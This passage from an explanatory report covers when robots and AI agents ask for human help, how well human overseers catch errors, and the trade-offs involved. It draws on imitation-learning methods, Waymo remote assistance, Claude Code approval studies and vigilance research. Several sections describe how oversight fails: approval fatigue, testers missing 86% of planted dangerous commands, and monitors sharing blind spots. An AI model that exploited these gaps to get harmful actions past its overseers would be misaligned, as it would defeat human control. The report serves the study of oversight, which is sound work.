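SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to start and end a takeover. If the prediction hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. LazyDAgger uses separate thresholds. The learner asks for help when the predicted difference between its action and the overseer's is large, and takes back control only when the actual difference has become much smaller. It can measure the actual difference during a takeover because it observes the overseer's action and can compute its own.

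Hoque and colleagues measure the overseer's burden as the number of overseer actions plus L for each switch of control, where L is again the length of one switch in robot steps. They tested both methods on a physical robot that smoothed, aligned and folded fabric, with a person answering its requests. Over ten attempts, SafeDAgger made 53 switches and used 34 human actions, while LazyDAgger made 21 switches and used 43 human actions. If each switch took as long as 30 robot actions, the burden would be 1,624 for SafeDAgger and 673 for LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger's burden is lower only when a switch takes less than about 0.28 of the time of one robot action.

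Longer takeovers also gave better results. The robot completed the task in eight of ten attempts with LazyDAgger and two of ten with SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot before the difficult part was over, and the robot then made slow progress and ran out of moves.

On three simulated robots, with a trained network as the overseer, LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and 88% fewer overseer actions than DAgger. LazyDAgger burdened the overseer less than SafeDAgger when the switching time L was above a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 7.6, so short takeovers can be the better choice where switching is almost instant.

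These calculations assume that the robot can pause while it waits for a person. A robot folding fabric can do this safely, but a car on a motorway has to ask early enough for someone to take over while it is still moving. Zhang and Cho tried predicting errors one second ahead and saw a similar downward trend in handovers, but their overseer was a program that needed no time to react.

### Asking at a target rate

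ThriftyDAgger lets the designer choose how often the learner should ask. The learner decides when to ask based on novelty, measured by the disagreement among five networks, and the estimated risk of failing the task. The risk estimate covers familiar but delicate moments, such as placing a ring over a peg, where the robot may fail even when the networks agree.

After each episode, the system recalculates its novelty and risk thresholds from the states the robot has visited. With a target of 1%, each threshold is the score that only 1% of those states exceed. Because either signal can trigger a request, the total rate can be as high as 2%. In the simulated peg task, novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%.

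The table gives totals for that task over 10,000 training steps, including failed attempts. A person answered throughout, and every method started with the same 2,687 recorded actions.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions during training | Success without help afterwards | Success with help available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
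| HG-DAgger (the human decides) | 124 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

A target of 1% therefore left the person in control for 42% of the steps, because the average takeover lasted 49 actions.

Hoque and colleagues attribute ThriftyDAgger's high success rate to the timing of its requests, but ThriftyDAgger also collected far more human actions than the other methods. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result, since behaviour cloning succeeded in only 24 of 100 trials with 4,004 recorded actions, more than LazyDAgger had in total. On a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar amounts of help. They succeeded without help in 12 and 10 of 15 trials respectively, too small a difference to rank them.

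### What happens to a 5% target when it snows

Suppose a delivery robot aims to ask on 5% of steps and uses only the novelty signal. Over 10,000 steps in summer, 500 of its recorded scores were above 0.20, so the threshold is 0.20. As long as conditions stay the same, the robot asks about 50 times in 1,000 steps.

Then it snows, and 40% of the new scores are above 0.20. The robot asks 400 times in 1,000 steps, eight times as often as the overseer planned. Asking this often is inconvenient, but it is the right response to unfamiliar conditions.

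The problem comes when the system recalculates the threshold. Suppose it has recorded another 10,000 steps in snow. To keep the rate at 5%, only 1,000 of the 20,000 scores can be above the new threshold. Even if all 1,000 come from snow, the robot will ask on at most 10% of snowy steps. It will stop asking in at least three-quarters of the snowy states it had classified as too unfamiliar, even if it has learned nothing about driving in snow.

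The opposite can happen when the robot improves. If the system rescores all its past states after each round of training, 5% of them will always be above the threshold, however small the scores become, so the robot will still ask about 50 times in 1,000 steps after it has mastered the task. A target rate makes the overseer's workload predictable, but it doesn't measure how much help the robot needs.

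### A rule that changes as the learner improves

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tried to adapt the learner's requests for help to its actual progress. Their method, AIM, starts with a person watching the learner and taking over when necessary. It then uses these takeovers to train a network that scores how likely the person would be to intervene.

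The score is −1 for the person's action in a given state and +1 for the learner's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. As in PVP, these values spread to earlier steps, so the score can rise before the learner makes its mistake. The learner asks when its score exceeds a threshold. As its actions become more like the person's, fewer of them receive +1, so it asks less often.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with two moments from simulated driving. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right. The person thought they needed to intervene, but the networks in an ensemble agreed, so a learner that asks when they disagree would not have asked for help. In the other, a more experienced learner was handling a curve well, but the networks disagreed enough that they would have triggered a request. AIM's score matched the person's decision both times. Across driving and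 grid-world tasks, AIM improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

AIM still depends on the quality of the initial supervision, because it assigns +1 only in states where the person has taken over. If the person never noticed a particular danger, AIM has no direct example of it and can detect it only if it resembles other dangers.

### One overseer for several robots

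A learner that asks for help frees the overseer to supervise other robots. In a ThriftyDAgger study, ten people each helped three simulated robots with the peg task and played a card-matching game between requests. With ThriftyDAgger, they completed an average of 9.2 robot tasks in 350 steps and found 33 pairs of cards. The figures were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with LazyDAgger, and 3.0 tasks and 18 pairs with SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots constantly and had no time for the game, but still completed only 5.1 tasks.

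Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants performed about 179 robot actions in those 350 steps. Three robots therefore kept them busy about half the time, and six robots of the same ability might have kept them busy the whole time.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide a group of overseers among a much larger fleet. They measure performance by the return on human effort:

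(overseers / robots) × total reward / (1 + human time spent helping).

Suppose ten overseers spend 20,000 steps helping 100 robots, which complete 5,000 tasks worth 1 unit of reward each. The study measures human time in hundreds of steps, so the return is (10/100) × 5,000/(1 + 200), or about 2.5. Completing twice as many tasks with the same help would double the return.

Their best method gives each robot a priority for human help. Robots that have fallen or got stuck come first because they can do nothing until someone resets them. Robots in unfamiliar states come next, followed by those likely to fail soon. At the start of training, however, the method leaves fallen robots where they are, because a person's time is better spent teaching than resetting robots that will soon fall again.

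In simulations with 100 robots and ten trained networks as overseers, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Its advantage was small with four physical robot arms and two human overseers. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which leads the robots, like RAVIOLI, to ask about choices that don't matter.

The return on human effort is a poor measure when accidents are serious. In the simulations, resetting a fallen robot took five steps, so a fall added only as much to the measured human effort as five steps of steering. The measure also excludes the time overseers spend waiting, and Hoque and colleagues assume that overseers can switch between robots instantly.

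Requests can also arrive together. Suppose ten overseers serve 100 robots, each of which needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. On average there are exactly enough overseers, but more than ten robots need help about 42% of the time. Some robots then have to wait, which is safe only if they can stop. If snow affects the whole fleet, the requests are no longer independent and the queue can be much longer.

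### When the learner is confidently wrong

A learner can't ask for help with a danger it doesn't detect. In the fabric experiment, both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask when its action was very different from the person's. In the peg task, LazyDAgger failed nine times out of 20 even with a person available to help. Some of those failures may have come from returning control to the robot too soon.

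ThriftyDAgger's novelty and risk signals compensate for some of each other's errors. With both signals and a person available, the trained robot succeeded in all 20 trials. It succeeded in 18 without the risk signal and in only 12 without the novelty signal. This fits the fact that the risk estimate is reliable only near states the robot has already seen. But 20 successes in 20 trials, as in RLIF's peg test, can't rule out a failure rate of up to 14%.

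Adding more networks doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. If none of the recordings includes ice, five networks may all treat an icy road as an ordinary wet one and all output hard braking. SafeDAgger has a similar weakness, because its second network receives the features that the learner's network extracted from the camera image. If those features leave out the ice, the second network can't detect it either. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantees by assuming that the agent can measure perfectly how far a state is from familiar ones, which none of these methods can do.

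Menda and colleagues also acknowledge that a familiar state can still be dangerous. Their method assumes that a skilled overseer avoids danger, so dangerous states are rare in the data. That assumption fails for tasks that always involve some danger, such as bringing a fork to a person's mouth. The networks may have been trained on thousands of examples and agree closely, but a small error could still injure the person.

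### Calibrated requests for help

Another approach is to test a model's confidence against known answers before relying on it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this for robots that use a large language model to plan their actions. Their system, KnowNo, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction:

1. The designer collects several hundred example situations, each with a known correct action.
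2. For each one, the language model proposes four possible actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
3. The designer notes the probability of the correct option in every example, and chooses a threshold that most of these probabilities reach.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

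Suppose a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4. If the threshold is 0.2, both options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

With 400 examples and a target success rate of 85%, the threshold would be roughly the 357th highest probability, which about 89% of the examples reach. The extra four percentage points allow for the chance that the examples are unrepresentative, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

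KnowNo meets its target success rate even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model often gives the correct option a probability of only 0.01, the threshold for keeping an option falls to about 0.01, so several options usually remain and the robot asks for help most of the time. An overconfident model therefore takes more of the overseer's time. In simulated and physical tests, KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10% to 24% less help than other methods.

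The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples and the person answers correctly. If the threshold was set in a kitchen with only plastic bowls, the guarantee does not cover a kitchen with metal ones. If the robot asks about 40% of its tasks and the person chooses wrongly in 5% of those cases, the success rate can fall by two percentage points.

The guarantee also covers only the average. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 instructions involve a hazard, and the model is confidently wrong about all 50 and confidently right about the rest. The robot succeeds 95% of the time without asking any questions. This meets a target of 85%, even though the robot fails every time there is a hazard.

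A stricter target would force the robot to ask about the hazards, but it requires many more examples. A failure rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples, or about 46,000 for the guarantee to hold with 99% confidence. With fewer examples, no threshold is low enough, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask.

Designers can also look for silent errors by having a person check random steps on which the learner didn't ask. To show with 95% confidence that such errors occur on fewer than one step in 1,000, the person would have to check about 3,000 steps and find no errors. At 0.8 seconds per step, this takes 40 minutes. Showing that they occur on fewer than one step in a million would take about 670 hours. The designer would have to repeat the checks whenever further training changed the learner.

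## Deployed systems and studies of people who monitor machines

Companies now run driverless cars and coding agents on a large scale, and their records show how much help these systems still get from people. Most of the training happened before the systems entered service, so the records do not directly measure how much human intervention the systems needed to learn. They do show how people oversee a system when nearly everything they see is safe, which is hard to test in short experiments.

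### Test drivers

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, which are occasions when the safety driver in the car takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) put the previous year's total at 4,498,066 miles, of which cars with a safety driver covered 3,945,171. If those cars averaged 20 miles per hour, their drivers watched the road for almost 200,000 hours, however rarely they took over.

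People often judge the progress of self-driving cars by miles per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of Uber's plans for driverless taxis, used DMV data to show that the figure for Uber's partner Nuro fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's cars may have got worse, but harder routes or more cautious safety drivers could also explain the drop.

The reported miles per disengagement can fall even if the system drives each route as well as before. Suppose a company tests on an easy route, with one disengagement per 10,000 miles, and a hard route, with one per 500. If it drives 90,000 miles on the first and 10,000 on the second, it reports 29 disengagements, or one per 3,448 miles. It then gets a deployment permit to carry passengers on the easy route and keeps testing only on the hard one. Companies don't have to report disengagements under a deployment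 permit, so the published figure drops to one per 500 miles. A company could also raise its figure by testing on easier roads.

The reports leave out private roads, other states and simulators, and the California DMV warns that they are not designed for comparing companies. In February 2026, the DMV proposed replacing them with records of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, among other things. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. It depends less on a safety driver's caution than a disengagement does, but none of the proposed measures counts how often a person helps a car. The DMV updated its rules on April 28, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous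 Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Monthly reporting starts on August 26, according to instructions from the California DMV (2026).

### Remote advice

Cars without a safety driver still get help from people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has remote staff who answer questions from the cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and may ask which lane they are meant to close. The staff member can look at the car's cameras, mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice.

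| Kind of help | Who starts it | What the person can do | When the person has to pay attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | The person | Take over the steering and brakes | The whole time |
| Remote advice at Waymo | The car | Answer a question or suggest a path | During a request |
| Roadside rescue | The company, once the car cannot continue | Drive the car away by hand | After the car has stopped |

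In the terms of the earlier experiments, a test driver is a human-gated overseer and remote advice is learner-gated. Waymo's remote staff don't watch the cars for mistakes, so they can't correct an error that the car doesn't detect.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for about 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which comes to at most 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars drive about 340 miles per staff hour, compared with 20 for a test driver at 20 miles per hour, so remote advice uses about one-seventeenth as much human time per mile. These figures exclude staff who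 rescue cars, talk to passengers or do other work.

Nobody outside the companies that run self-driving cars knows how often the cars request human help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure, and all seven refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo wrote to the senator that its rate of requests per mile had fallen materially, but gave no numbers. It argued that the raw count is a poor measure of the system, because a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and usually resolves the issue before anyone responds. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the proportion of sessions that changed the car's plan, which Markey also requested and Waymo did not provide.

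Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. Tesla said in its reply that, as a last resort, an operator can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, his office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car was uncertain and had properly asked a remote assistant for help, but the assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can reject a path that its sensors show is blocked, but if it asks for help because it can't interpret the scene, it may have no good way to check the answer.

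### When many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the effects in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

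Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the remaining 63 or fewer. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how many were due to the unlit traffic lights.

The blackout had made many cars ask for help at once, as snow can with a whole fleet of robots. Waymo responded by letting staff mark a whole region as having a blackout, so that each car has less need to ask about each traffic light. One answer then serves hundreds of cars because they share the same uncertainty, but a wrong answer would also reach all of them.

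If advice isn't enough, someone has to go to the car. Waymo tells passengers that its roadside staff will arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. Police and firefighters sometimes can't wait that long. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an emergency in Austin in which an officer, in contact with Waymo, needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and then drove the car into a parking garage. The episode took less than three minutes, and an ambulance had to find another route. A count of interventions would not distinguish this rescue from one that moved an empty car from a quiet street.

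### Approvals and interruptions

Coding agents leave more detailed records than cars. Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer, and its original default was to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed its use in late 2025 and early 2026. The study distinguishes three kinds of human involvement:

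- With full auto-approval, the agent acts throughout a session without asking for permission.
- In an interruption, the user stops the agent while it is working.
- In a request for clarification, the agent stops and asks the user a question.

The figures by experience level come from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

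Suppose a session has 20 turns, each with five commands that need approval. A new user who approves every command answers 100 prompts and interrupts once on average. An experienced user with auto-approval answers none and interrupts 1.8 times on average. Total interventions fall from 101 to 1.8, although the experienced user interrupts almost twice as often.

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. The records also don't show whether a user who didn't interrupt was watching or had left the room.

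In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The study did not measure whether the agent asked at the right moments.

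Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that people had just stopped correcting mistakes. But Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, and improvements in the model, the product and the users' skill could all have contributed to these changes.

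The study also covers 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified these actions too and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. It classified only 0.8% of all the actions as irreversible, so an overseer who reviewed every action would mostly be reviewing actions that someone could undo.

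### What people approve

An approval protects against harm only if the person reads what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but rejected 39% of plans. This gap doesn't prove that users approve commands carelessly, because most commands are safe and a plan gives the user more to disagree with. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

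Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

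A program that checks each command, much like the blockers in earlier experiments, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic now uses it by default for most individual users and small teams. The company ran the study to decide whether the program could replace human approval, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But the testers missed an average of 86% of the dangerous commands, so real users could do much better and still miss many.

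The testers would have added little to the program, because they caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 15% of the commands it stopped, so the testers and the program tended to miss the same ones. Using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, but such a review would have to be much more careful than the testers' to help.

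People miss fewer threats when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game, played 40,000 times, in which players decided whether to approve an agent's commands. The miss rate of one in three is only a rough guide, because the players chose to take part and some commands were ambiguous. But it is far below the 86% in Anthropic's study, where nobody had told the testers to look for threats.

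### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when radar operators were missing signals towards the end of their shifts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the later ones. Because most of the decline came early, an overseer working two-hour shifts would spend most of each shift at the lower level of detection.

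People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

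One explanation was that people get used to pressing the "no" key and sometimes press it before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* by letting volunteers correct their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. In later experiments by Wolfe's group with more realistic luggage images, people still missed many targets even when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button therefore helps when someone presses the wrong key by accident, but not when they never saw the danger.

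The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

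Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous and its overseer misses 30% of the dangerous ones. In a million actions, 100 would be dangerous and the overseer would miss about 30. At 0.8 seconds per action, the pace of the Pong overseer, stopping the other 70 would take 222 hours of watching. An overseer with the miss rate of Anthropic's testers would miss about 86.

A 30% miss rate may be optimistic here, since danger is 100 times rarer than in the hardest version of the luggage task. As an agent improves, its overseer sees fewer dangerous actions. People who rarely see a target give up searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. In every 1,000 pictures in the luggage task, the volunteers would miss about 35 of the 500 tools when tools were most common, and about three of the ten when they were rarest. Making the tools 50 times rarer thus reduced the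 number missed by a factor of only about 12.

The total number of misses still fell when danger became rarer, so an agent's improvement is worth having even if the overseer becomes less reliable. But a designer who measures the overseer under one set of conditions can be misled by relying on the result under another. Applying the 7% miss rate to ten tools among 1,000 pictures would predict 0.7 misses, less than a quarter of the actual number. Experiments with blockers carry this risk because researchers often start the learner near danger to collect examples faster. An overseer who sees a catastrophe every few minutes during training may be much less reliable when only one occurs in a month.

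One remedy is to make danger look more common than it is. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback, which helped them stay alert to rare targets afterwards. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A company could occasionally show users of coding agents a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic did once per tester. This would also measure how often users miss dangerous commands, but it would add interruptions. The method is harder to use with cars, because nobody can put a fake pedestrian in front of a safety driver on a public road.

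### The time it takes to regain control

A person who notices the danger may still act too late. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people rode in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles per hour. The car occasionally prompted them to take over when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond. Typical times were about 4.5 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. At that speed, a car travels about 190 metres in 6 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7.

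In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) compared warnings given 5 and 7 seconds before a simulated car reached an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Measuring only how quickly they touched the wheel would not have revealed the worse handling.

These delays apply even if the car alerts the driver at the right time. A safety driver also has to notice the danger without a warning, probably after hours in which the car has made no mistakes, and the time between mistakes grows as the car improves.

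Companies that rely on remote advice try to avoid the problem by never needing a quick answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Even the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's study would then be fast enough, provided the truck recognises that it needs help and has somewhere safe to stop.
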